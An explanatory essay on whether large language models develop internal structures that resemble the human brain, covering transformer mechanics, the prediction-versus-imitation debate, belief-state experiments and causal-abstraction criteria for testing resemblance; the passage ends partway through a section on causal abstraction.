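# Do large language models learn internal structures that resemble the human brain, and how could that be tested?

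## What are we comparing when we compare a language model with a brain?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The predictions come from a neural network, which is made of simple arithmetic units whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network to predict enormous amounts of text, nearly all of it written by people. Does a network that predicts this text well enough develop parts that work like parts of the brain, such as a memory system or circuits for emotion, or does it produce similar text by unrelated means?

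The two fields share some history, but not much. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and artificial neural networks descend from that idea. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the historian of science Matthew Cobb calls it "complete rubbish" as a description of nervous systems. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, owes the brain even less. Its inventors wanted better machine translation, as the pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic points out in *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously* (2026). They didn't build brain-like structures into it, so any that a language model has must have developed during training.

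### One sentence through a transformer

After the words "The dogs in my bedroom", anyone who knows English expects "are" rather than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. A transformer can make the same prediction through a series of steps that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in detail in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here there are five, one per word. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream itself does no processing. At any depth, it is the sum of the original vector and what the earlier layers have added.

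Then come the layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each has two halves. The first half consists of attention heads, components that copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head multiplies the vector $x_i$ at each position by learned matrices to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and a key, $k_i = W_K x_i$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the scores into shares $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. What it adds to the stream at position $i$ is

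$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j .$$

The shares $A_{ij}$ determine where the information comes from and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ what gets copied. In the example, a head at "bedroom" might give most of its attention to "dogs" and copy over the information that the subject is plural. In a real model, many heads would split this work. Without attention, the model would have to predict the next word from "bedroom" alone. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers can learn little more than which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Such a model would probably rank "is" above the plural verb.

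The second half of each layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on every position separately and recombines the information already there. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "bedroom" by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities, which are high for "are" and "were", low for "is", and close to zero for nearly everything else. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again. Each run is called a pass, and the numbers the network computes during it are its activations. "Attention" in a transformer means the weighted copying described above, and Neuroskeptic warns that psychologists mean something very different by the word.

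A language model learns the weights in its matrices through training. In the first stage, pretraining, it predicts the next token across a large body of mostly human text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right tokens more probable. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant with a steady character by training it on example conversations, people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and tasks with answers that a program can check. The effects of pretraining can persist after this. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because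 people write "30" more often.

### The brain systems that matter here

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and some 100 trillion connections between them. Four of its systems come up repeatedly in comparisons with language models.

The language network is a set of frontal and temporal regions, usually on the left, that respond selectively to language, whether a person hears it, reads it or produces it. The hippocampus, a curled structure deep in each temporal lobe, forms new memories of events and helps retrieve them from a partial cue. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, maintains goals and guides behaviour towards them, which includes monitoring one's own speech while speaking. Emotion depends on circuits that link the amygdala, the hypothalamus, the brainstem and parts of the cortex, rather than on a single region. These circuits register whether something is good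 or bad for the organism and adjust the body and behaviour in response.

The newsletter writer Sam (2024), in *How LLMs are and are not like the brain*, likens a transformer to one huge piece of association cortex, the tissue that encodes which things go together. The prefrontal cortex contains a lot of this tissue, and it expanded greatly in human evolution, while the hippocampus and amygdala changed much less. In a brain, the goals that guide association cortex come from the rest of the nervous system and the body, and Sam argues that the goals a language model can pursue are far simpler. Sam stresses that the analogy is only approximate, and no measurement supports it, but it raises the possibility that a model might resemble one kind of brain tissue well but the rest of the brain poorly.

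Of the four, the language network matters most for what follows, but not all neuroscientists accept that it exists. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, argue that its regions are strongly interconnected, selective for language and causally necessary for it. A reply in the same journal, *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* (2025), rejects the idea of a small, fixed, segregated network. In a newer study reported by Stanford (2026), researchers analysed more than 1,900 scans made with fMRI, a form of brain imaging that tracks blood oxygen and is precise to millimetres in space but only to seconds in time. They could pick out the network from brain activity alone, even in people who were resting, doing a puzzle or listening to music. This is good evidence that the regions form a unit, though other parts of the brain may still contribute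 to language.

### Knowing a language and using it

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues argue against inferring from fluent text that whatever produced it can think. They distinguish two abilities. Formal competence is knowing a language, for example knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" rather than "is", or that English permits "a beautiful 5 days in New York" although "a days" is wrong. Functional competence is using the language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation and guessing what other people think. Telling a 15-year-old that they can't go to a bar takes some grammar, as well as knowledge of a law and an inference from it.

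In the human brain, language and reasoning are separable. Mahowald and colleagues review imaging studies in which the language network responds reliably to sentences but not to arithmetic, logic, computer code, music or reasoning about other people's minds. They also cite global aphasia, a condition typically caused by a stroke, which leaves a person with only a handful of words. Some people with aphasia this severe can still play chess, do arithmetic and work out what caused what. This second line of evidence is harder to explain away because it doesn't depend on exactly where one draws the borders of the language network.

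Kean (2026) has since extended both lines of evidence to formal logic. The language network was not engaged when healthy adults reasoned logically in the scanner, and patients with severe aphasia did the logic tasks normally. Inductive reasoning, finding a rule that fits the examples, engaged the multiple demand network, a set of regions involved in many kinds of goal-directed behaviour. Deductive reasoning engaged neither network, although many scientists had expected the multiple demand network to matter for logic generally, according to the McGovern Institute at MIT. So the brain has no single system for reasoning that a model could be compared with.

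The two competences can also develop at different times in a model. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations* follows one model through its training. Between 5 and 13 billion training tokens, the model began to write well-formed prose, and its activations began to predict recordings from the left side of the brain better than those from the right. Its scores on tests of school mathematics and common sense did not follow the same timing. Mahowald and colleagues concluded that models had nearly mastered formal competence in English but were patchy in functional competence. That described models in early 2024 and is now out of date. The distinction still matters because it concerns the mechanisms behind each competence. A model could closely match the brain's language network and still reason in a way that no human brain does.

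### Physical differences

A brain and a language model are built very differently. Neurons communicate in spikes, brief electrical pulses whose rate and pattern both carry information, whereas a unit in a transformer outputs a single continuous number. Quanta Magazine reports that it takes an artificial network of five to eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron. Signals between neurons are chemical, and besides fast transmitters they include neuromodulators, which spread across whole brain regions and change how those regions operate over seconds to minutes. "You would have no idea where to put that in a neural network," the neurobiologist Mac Shine told the magazine. A brain also regulates temperature, blood pressure and hunger while it thinks, and a language model has no body to regulate.

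The wiring also differs. Cortex has many loops in which higher areas feed back to lower ones, and only the relevant parts are active at any moment. As *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) notes, a conventional transformer sends every token through the same fixed sequence of layers. Within a single pass, nothing returns to an earlier layer. Between passes there is a loop of sorts, because the model feeds each word it produces back in as input. A model that writes out long reasoning before it answers uses this loop heavily. But only the chosen token carries information from the last layer back to the first, and it is a far narrower channel than the feedback in cortex. A model's weights also stay fixed while it is in use, so a conversation changes only its activations, whereas a brain's connections keep changing with experience.

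An essay in The Transmitter, *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, points to a difference in computation as well as materials. Most operations in a neural network multiply activity by weights, but attention multiplies one set of activities by another, which would be awkward to do with neurons. König and Negrello (2026) are more hopeful in *The neuroscience of transformers*. They note that neuroscientists have long described neurons whose response to one input scales with another, and propose that a cortical column, a vertical group of neurons running through the six layers of the cortex, could do something like attention. Feedback from other areas would act as the queries, and signals rising from the column's middle layer would supply the content. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and do not claim a literal match with the equations. König and Negrello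 accept nearly every difference listed above but still see a likeness, because they are comparing computations rather than materials.

### Five levels of resemblance

Two calculators illustrate how that is possible. If you enter 12 × 13 on each, both show 156, so their outputs agree. They may still represent numbers differently, with one storing 12 in binary, as 1100, and the other storing it as two separate decimal digits. They may also use different algorithms, if one adds up thirteen 12s and the other adds 12 × 10 and 12 × 3. Their large-scale organisation differs if one has a store for intermediate results and a separate unit for arithmetic, while the other uses a single processor for both. Even if all of this is the same, their physical material may differ, because one may be a silicon chip and the other a box of brass gears.

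These five levels refine a scheme from 1982, when the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that a full account of an information-processing system needs three levels. The computational level states what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level describes its representations and procedures, and the implementation level describes how those take physical form. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) illustrates Marr's levels with the task of sorting a list of names. Several procedures can sort the list, and either a laptop or a person with index cards can carry out any of them.

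| Level | What has to match | In a language model and a brain | Nearest level in Marr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Responses to the same inputs | Both continue "The dogs in my bedroom" with "are" | Computational |
| Representation | The form in which each encodes information | Whether both encode "dogs" and "wolves" as similar | Algorithmic |
| Algorithm | The steps from input to response | Whether both find the subject of a verb by the same steps | Algorithmic |
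| Large-scale organisation | The division into parts and the routes between them | Whether both keep language apart from reasoning | Between algorithmic and implementation |
| Physical material | What the system consists of | Cells and chemicals in one, silicon chips in the other | Implementation |

The table's levels match Marr's only loosely in two places. Marr has no separate level for large-scale organisation, although Ku and colleagues note that later theorists, Allen Newell and John Anderson, wanted to separate an algorithm from the cognitive architecture that runs it, which is a similar idea. Neural networks also blur the line between algorithm and implementation, because the weights are both the program and the machinery. Ku and colleagues therefore place a model's units and circuits at the implementation level, whereas in the table the implementation is the chip and the circuits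 belong to the levels above it.

Marr's lower levels of description determine the higher ones, but not the reverse. Chandaria and colleagues describe this in terms of supervenience, meaning that a system's complete physical details determine its algorithm, and its algorithm determines what it computes. Two systems can give the same answer to every input while using different algorithms, and systems that use the same algorithm can be made of different materials.

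Whether language models contain brain-like parts is a question about the middle three levels. The models clearly resemble people at the level of output and clearly differ from brains at the level of material. The difference in material doesn't settle whether they are alike at the levels between. Chandaria and colleagues observe that a simulated calculator really does add, although a simulated hurricane makes nobody wet. The mechanisms of memory storage and information routing seem more like adding than like weather; whether conscious experience does too is a separate dispute. Evidence bears on some of the middle levels more directly than on others. For instance, when a model's activations predict brain recordings, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, take that as a sign of shared representation but ask for further evidence before inferring a shared mechanism.

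Suppose a model recalls a name that the user mentioned an hour ago. A person with a working hippocampus can do the same, so the outputs match. But the model and the brain may still differ in the form in which they store the name, the steps they use to retrieve it, and how the component responsible relates to the rest of the system.

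## Why might predicting human text produce brain-like parts, and why might it not?

During pretraining, a model is scored only on the probability it gave to the token that came next, so it isn't directly rewarded for having anything like a hippocampus. Brain-like parts might develop anyway, because human brains produced most of the text and its regularities reflect what those brains were doing. A network that learns enough of these regularities might end up doing some of the same things.

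### The argument for convergence

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, quote the remark and call this kind of intuition natural but not formal. The intuition is easy to see with chess notation, where a model that has learned only which moves tend to follow which will soon predict illegal ones. It can do better by keeping track of the board. By the same reasoning, a model can predict a quarrel better if it represents what each person wants.

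Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, goes much further, arguing in an online discussion that a network trained to predict another network's outputs becomes an increasingly accurate copy of it, given enough data and capacity. Cannell reasons that because brains are networks and internet text is their output, a model that reached very low error would have to simulate human minds, and that a good enough simulation of a mind is a mind. Cannell makes a narrower claim about existing models, which is that they work much like the brain's language cortex, not like the whole brain.

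Cannell's other reason is that language cortex itself learns by predicting its future input, from similar data. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, develops this idea using predictive coding, an influential theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. A child learns to add partly because adding helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". An adult doing a sum isn't thinking about prediction, and on this view neither is a model.

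The essay also compares the internal structures that result. To predict where lines break, Claude, Anthropic's model, tracks its position in the line using helix-shaped patterns in a six-dimensional space. In animals, cells near the hippocampus that track location have joint activity shaped like a torus, the surface of a doughnut. These are good examples of prediction, or learning more generally, producing something much richer than a table of word frequencies. They are weaker evidence that brains and models develop the same structures, because the shapes and tasks differ.

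Cannell accepts that endlessly many different circuits can approximate one another, so low error guarantees a match only in output. A match in algorithm requires a further premise, either that there are few good ways to predict language or that training tends to find the ones brains use. Some evidence fits this premise. As one model learned to write well-formed prose, its activations came to predict activity in the left side of the brain better than in the right. But the premise is an empirical claim that could be true of grammar and false of memory or emotion.

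### Predicting a person and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warnings about advanced AI, draws a different conclusion from the fact that models learn to predict human text. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting a person is a different and harder task than being that person. The internet probably contains lists of hashes, which are scrambled strings computed from a piece of text, each followed by the original text. Anyone can write such a list by choosing the text first and running a program to get the hash. A model that reads from left to right sees the hash first, so it would have to crack the hash to predict the text.

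More ordinary text has the same asymmetry. Scientists writing a paper look at their data and report the result, while the model has to guess how the experiment came out. It also has to work out which mistakes people will make in conversation, though they make them without trying. Yudkowsky thinks it would be surprising if these models ended up thinking the way people do, because their task differs from being human and gradual adjustment of weights differs from natural selection.

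Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that we can infer little about a model that is far from perfect from how hard perfect prediction is. Suppose you play rock-paper-scissors and see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, yet a program that wins a third of its games has done nothing impressive. The reply also counts against Cannell's argument, which likewise concerns a model with very low error.

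Christiano's main point is that the training objective doesn't settle whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or does that thinking by predicting what a human would say. To test this, you could ask a model to forecast how a news story will end, then ask it to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the ending step by step, and take a second forecast from that text. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from reproducing steps that people use, and the steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people. Christiano expected each method to have advantages, because a model also knows a lot about news stories that no person does. Current models often reason at length in writing before they answer, which looks like the second method, although post-training has also shaped this habit. Even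 so, the written steps are outputs, and they could match a person's steps while the computation that produces each word is quite different.

Another commenter pointed out that a network has limited capacity, so training favours whatever reduces error using the least of it. When people make a systematic mistake, the way to predict it that takes the least capacity may be to run the process that causes it. Random slips aren't worth modelling in such detail. Training should therefore produce human-like methods for the abilities where those methods need the least capacity, and shortcuts for the rest. GPT-4's trouble with lists of 29 letters looks like the result of a shortcut, since people don't count that way.

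The word "simulator", also used in this debate, is easy to misread. The pseudonymous writer janus, quoted in a comment under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, applies it to any model trained to predict data of this kind. When such a model writes, what evolves in the simulation is the text, such as a conversation or story, which unfolds according to the learned probabilities. This doesn't imply that each pass through the network simulates the writer's brain.

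### What a predictor has to keep track of

Computational mechanics, a theory physicists first developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, describes exactly what good prediction requires for simple sources of text. Suppose the text comes from a hidden Markov model, a process whose hidden state determines the probabilities of which symbol it emits and which state it moves to next. An ideal predictor knows these probabilities but can't see the state, so it needs a belief state, which is just a list of the probabilities of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

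Take an invented writer who is either calm or angry. When calm, the writer uses a harsh word with probability 0.1, and when angry with probability 0.6. From one word to the next, the mood stays the same with probability 0.9. The predictor starts from even odds, and the first word is harsh. An angry writer would produce this word six times as often as a calm one, so the probability that the writer was angry rises to

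$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.857 .$$

The mood may have changed before the next word, so the probability of anger falls to $0.857 \times 0.9 + 0.143 \times 0.1 = 0.786$. The probability that the next word is harsh is then $0.786 \times 0.6 + 0.214 \times 0.1 = 0.493$, up from 0.35 at the start.

Shai and colleagues write both steps as a single rule. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, then after a symbol $x$ the new belief is

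$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}} .$$

Each entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to one. With calm listed first and angry second, the matrix for a harsh word is

$$T^{(\text{harsh})} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0.01 \\ 0.06 & 0.54 \end{pmatrix} .$$

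Multiplying $(0.5, 0.5)$ by it gives $(0.075, 0.275)$, and dividing by the total, 0.35, gives $(0.214, 0.786)$ as before. The table adds one more word to the example.

| Words so far | Probability that the writer is angry at the next word | Probability that the next word is harsh |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.350 |
| Harsh | 0.786 | 0.493 |
| Harsh, harsh | 0.865 | 0.533 |
| Harsh, mild | 0.596 | 0.398 |
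| Mild, harsh | 0.708 | 0.454 |

The last two rows contain the same words in a different order but lead to different beliefs, because the more recent word is better evidence of the present mood. Counting harsh words would therefore not be enough. The predictor must represent how moods change, including how long they last, and in that sense it contains a model of the writer.

But the predictor doesn't contain a copy of the writer. The writer is always either angry or calm, while the predictor's belief about which can take a different value after every new sequence of words. Shai and colleagues point out that predicting a process often takes a much larger mechanism than generating it, which makes part of Yudkowsky's argument precise. Cause and effect are also reversed, because the harsh words that anger produces in the writer are what cause the predictor to assign a higher probability to anger.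 A calm writer who uses a harsh word raises that probability just as much, so the predictor tracks anger without being angry. Emotion vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that stand for emotion concepts, could in principle be beliefs of this sort.

### Belief states inside transformers

An ideal predictor needs belief states, but a trained network might use a cruder method. Shai and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on symbols from hidden Markov models. One process had three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about its hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers recorded the transformer's residual stream, 64 numbers at each position, used linear regression to look for a two-dimensional projection that matched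 the ideal beliefs, and found the fractal there. It emerged gradually during training and also appeared on inputs that the regression hadn't used. It disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

In this process, the belief and the next-symbol probabilities contain the same information, so the fractal could just reflect the model's next-symbol predictions. A second process separates the two. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. Distances between the transformer's internal representations closely followed distances between these beliefs, with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. So training on the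 next token alone can lead a network to represent information that is useful only for predicting later tokens.

These experiments used tiny processes and didn't show whether the networks used the beliefs they contained. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit problem perfectly without representing the beliefs in this linear form, so even this small task doesn't require that format.

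In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available language models trained on ordinary data. They prompted the models with 20,000-token strings of the letters F, Q and V, generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Thirty of these were newly designed, so they were unlikely to be in the training data. The language models had to work out each process from the prompt alone. At the best layer, linear regression recovered the beliefs with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the part of the activations that carried the belief. Predictions remained about as good as the unaltered model's when they inserted suitable values, but got much worse when they inserted an unrelated belief. This is better evidence than regression alone because it suggests that the models use the beliefs to predict.

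Strings of letters are very different from human writing. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary-looking text while a hidden variable with eight states, arranged in a ring, influenced its choice of words. A small transformer trained on the text tracked the variable with an $R^2$ of 0.49. But a transformer trained on similar text in which the variable moved between states at random reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score seems to have come from inferring the current state from recent words, and only a little from learning which state was likely to follow.

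The evidence is even weaker for fully natural text, because nobody knows its true hidden states. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features with the geometry that beliefs should have. Five of 13 candidates passed at least one of two predictive tests, while none of three randomly assembled groups did. The candidate best supported by interventions seemed to concern whether a text was in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

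Predicting a conversation requires beliefs about more than one speaker. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) finds that transformers trained on exchanges between two artificial agents develop separable representations of beliefs about each agent. The agents are far simpler than people, but the result fits the idea of a predictor as an observer. A person in an argument has their own mood and an opinion about the other person's mood, whereas a model predicting the transcript needs only beliefs about the two people.

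### When the task doesn't produce the mechanism

Belief states specify what information a predictor needs, but not how it computes that information. To test whether a task produces a particular mechanism, researchers need a case where they already know which mechanism to look for.

Navigation is one such case. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, that fire whenever an animal is at one of many points in a hexagonal lattice. Neuroscientists associate them with path integration, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Several groups had reported that neural networks trained on path integration develop grid cells, which would be a striking example of convergence. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested how often this happens. The researchers trained more than 11,000 networks to track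 a position in a simulated arena. Most learned the task, but few developed anything like grid cells. This was despite the researchers counting any network with a single grid-like unit and concentrating on settings close to those that had produced grids before.

Whether grids formed depended on how the network had to output its position. No grids formed when the output was ordinary coordinates or simple bumps of activity. Grids did form when the target was a bump surrounded by a specially tuned ring of inhibition, which the hippocampal cells it was supposed to represent don't have. Even then, almost all the networks had grids of a single spacing, while animals have several. In a follow-up, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in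 trained networks.

Other researchers read the evidence differently. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theories, describes several networks that do form a set of grid cells when trained to path-integrate. In some of the models it covers, requiring an efficient code for position produces the hexagons, and path integration then aligns their axes. Researchers disagree partly about which extra conditions are reasonable for a brain. Still, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete's 11,000 networks make it hard to argue that accurate navigation alone is enough to produce grid cells.

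The second case is closer to language models because it involves a transformer that predicts tokens. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of planets orbiting stars, all simulated using Newton's laws. The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have adapted easily to predicting the force on a planet, which depends on two masses and the distance between them. The researchers trained it further on forces, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They got a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. A comparison model with access to the true masses, positions and velocities recovered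 Newton's law every time.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of this failure to the set-up. The original model had to learn from scratch which of 7,000 position tokens lay near each other, and did so poorly. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make them robust. A transformer given the last 100 positions then encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, as if it were fitting a curve to the whole orbit the way Kepler did. It encoded forces less precisely, with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. When they restricted the transformer to the last two positions, the pattern reversed, and it encoded forces with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. The 100-position transformer made better long-range predictions.

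So the same data led to two coherent mechanisms, depending on how much context the model had. These were small models of planets rather than people, but the result is relevant to the comparison with brains. Unlike a human reader, a language model can attend directly to words thousands of tokens back. If brains process language as they do partly because their memory for exact words is short, training may not push a model without that limit toward the same method.

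### What text leaves out

A model trained to predict text benefits from representing a difference between two brain states only if that difference shows up in the text. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in models trained on the board game Othello. When asked to reconstruct the board, a model often got some squares wrong, but its incorrect board frequently had the same legal next moves as the real one, so the model had recovered as much of the board as it needed to predict moves.

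A model may be able to predict an angry writer's text without representing much of what happens in the writer's brain. The amygdala and hypothalamus are active, the heart beats faster, and the writer may feel an urge to leave the room. If all of this affects the text only by making harsh words more frequent, a predictor can replace it with a single probability. An actor who used harsh words in the same pattern without feeling anything would produce equally good training data. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same stream of symbols, and they expect transformers to learn beliefs about the smallest of them, regardless of which one produced the text.

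Finished text also leaves out most of the process of writing it. A paragraph that took an hour and three drafts usually reaches the model without the pauses or the deleted sentences. Other texts fill some of the gaps, since people publish drafts, keep diaries and write textbooks about the heart. A model can learn from these texts that anger raises the pulse and use that fact to predict the next line of a novel, but this doesn't require any part that regulates a pulse.

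These gaps affect some brain systems more than others. Grammar influences nearly every word, so text contains a great deal of evidence about what the language network does, but almost none about how the brain controls blood pressure. If prediction produces brain-like parts at all, they are most likely to be found in language processing. Memory is an intermediate case. Text shows that writers can recall a name from many pages back, and a model that learns to do the same will predict text better, but text contains little evidence about how writers store the name.

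## What separates simulating a brain from reproducing its outputs?

A program that recalls a name an hour after hearing it reproduces one output of human memory. To simulate that memory, it would also have to go through the steps a brain takes to recall the name, at some chosen level of detail. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom make this distinction in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), a study of what it would take to copy a brain into software, but they use "simulation" differently. They call a program a simulation if it matches only the outward results, and an emulation if it also matches the internal causal dynamics.

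### Five criteria

A machine can resemble a brain to several degrees, from reproducing its outputs to simulating it. Suppose a person adds 4, 5 and 6 by adding 4 and 5, keeping the 9 in mind, and then adding 6, and a machine also answers 15. The machine could resemble the person in five ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Criterion | What the adding machine must do | What could still differ |
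|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | Give the right sum for any three numbers | It may look up the answer in a stored list |
| Same intermediate states | Contain a 9 before it answers 15 | It may never use the 9 |
| Same causal relations among the states | Answer 9 if someone changes the stored 9 to a 3 | It may break down in other ways than a person does |
| Same behaviour under damage and in novel conditions | Make a person's mistakes when it loses the 9 or gets unusually large numbers | It may do in one sweep what a person does by going back and forth |
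| Same organisation in time | Take the steps in the same order and rhythm, with the same repetitions | Its material |

A stored list of answers can meet only the weakest criterion, matching outputs. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds whole conversations this way. Matching intermediate states is harder, but a match doesn't show what those states do. Researchers often look for such states with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

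The same problem arises when the two systems are a language model and a brain. Tosato, Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, suggest comparing the effects of disturbing each system. Neuroscientists have long mapped language in the brain by studying injuries and by stimulating the cortex electrically, and researchers can do much the same to a model by removing weights or forcing activations up or down. In their view, comparable effects would suggest that the algorithms are equivalent. The evidence is stronger when the effects are more specific. Any adder goes wrong if it loses one of its inputs, but we learn more about a machine's steps if it loses the 9 and then answers 6, as a forgetful person might.

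Timing matters because the cortex has feedback loops that a single pass through a transformer lacks. The two could still match causally, because a loop that runs three times has the same causal structure as a chain of three identical steps. Successive layers could therefore, in principle, do what a cortical circuit does in successive rounds of feedback. But the circuit can keep looping for longer on a difficult sentence, whereas a single pass ends at the last layer. Overall speed matters less, and Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to run faster or slower than the original.

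### Why a mapping alone is too cheap

Every criterion except the first needs a mapping, a rule that matches the states of one system to the states of the other. If any mapping is allowed, these criteria are far too easy to meet. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that an ordinary object such as a rock can be mapped to any computation of a certain kind. David Chalmers sets out this argument step by step and then answers it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

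Suppose a machine only alternates between two states, A and B, and we want to map those states onto a rock's from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from the rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so its exact physical state never repeats. If we call its states in the seven successive minutes $s_1$ to $s_7$, we can map A to "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" and B to "$s_2$ or $s_4$ or $s_6$". Under this mapping, the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the machine does. The method works for any machine that has a finite number of states and takes no input, so the rock implements all of them. If having a mind were only a matter of implementing the right program of this kind, the rock would have one. Someone could similarly relabel a language model's activations until they matched a recording from a hippocampus.

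Chalmers replies that Putnam's mapping describes only what the rock happened to do. To implement a program, a system must also satisfy counterfactual conditions: if it were in state A, it would move to state B, however it had reached A and even if its surroundings had been slightly different. This must hold for every transition in the program, including those that don't occur on a particular run. Putnam doesn't show that a rock meets these conditions.

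Chalmers then shows that these conditions are still too weak. Most physical systems probably have parts that are stable and regular enough to meet them for any program that takes no input. A machine can also be made to meet them for a program that takes input, without doing that program's computation. Suppose two machines answer zero to every number, but only one first works out whether the number is prime. If the other machine is given a dial with many positions and a record of all the inputs it has received, every history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state. A mapping can then match each of these states to the state the prime-tester would be in after the same inputs. All the counterfactuals hold, even though the machine never tests whether a number is prime.

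Chalmers responds by requiring that the program's state have several parts, each corresponding to a separate region of the physical system. The parts must be able to vary independently, and every combination of their states must lead to the right next combination. A system built to fake this would need each part to record the states of all the others. With three parts, it would triple in size at every step and be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as large after 100 steps. Chalmers concedes that such a system is logically possible and shouldn't count, but leaves open what further condition would exclude it.

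*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, in which over a finite period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a program does on one run. The argument matters most for consciousness, because it is hard to see how something a brain could have done but didn't would affect what it experiences now. It matters less for mechanisms, because a device that would have returned the same name for any cue isn't working as a memory, even if the name was right this time.

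### Swapping a value inside a network

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make the idea of a causal mapping precise. They describe both the physical system and the program as causal models, each a set of variables with a rule that computes every variable from others. Let $L$ be the detailed model, such as a neural network with all its units, and $H$ the simpler one, such as an algorithm. An intervention $i$ changes something in $L$, for example by fixing a unit at a chosen value. A map $\tau$ translates states of $L$ into states of $H$, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions in the same way. The algorithm $H$ is a causal abstraction of the network if

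$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. In words, it makes no difference whether you intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm.

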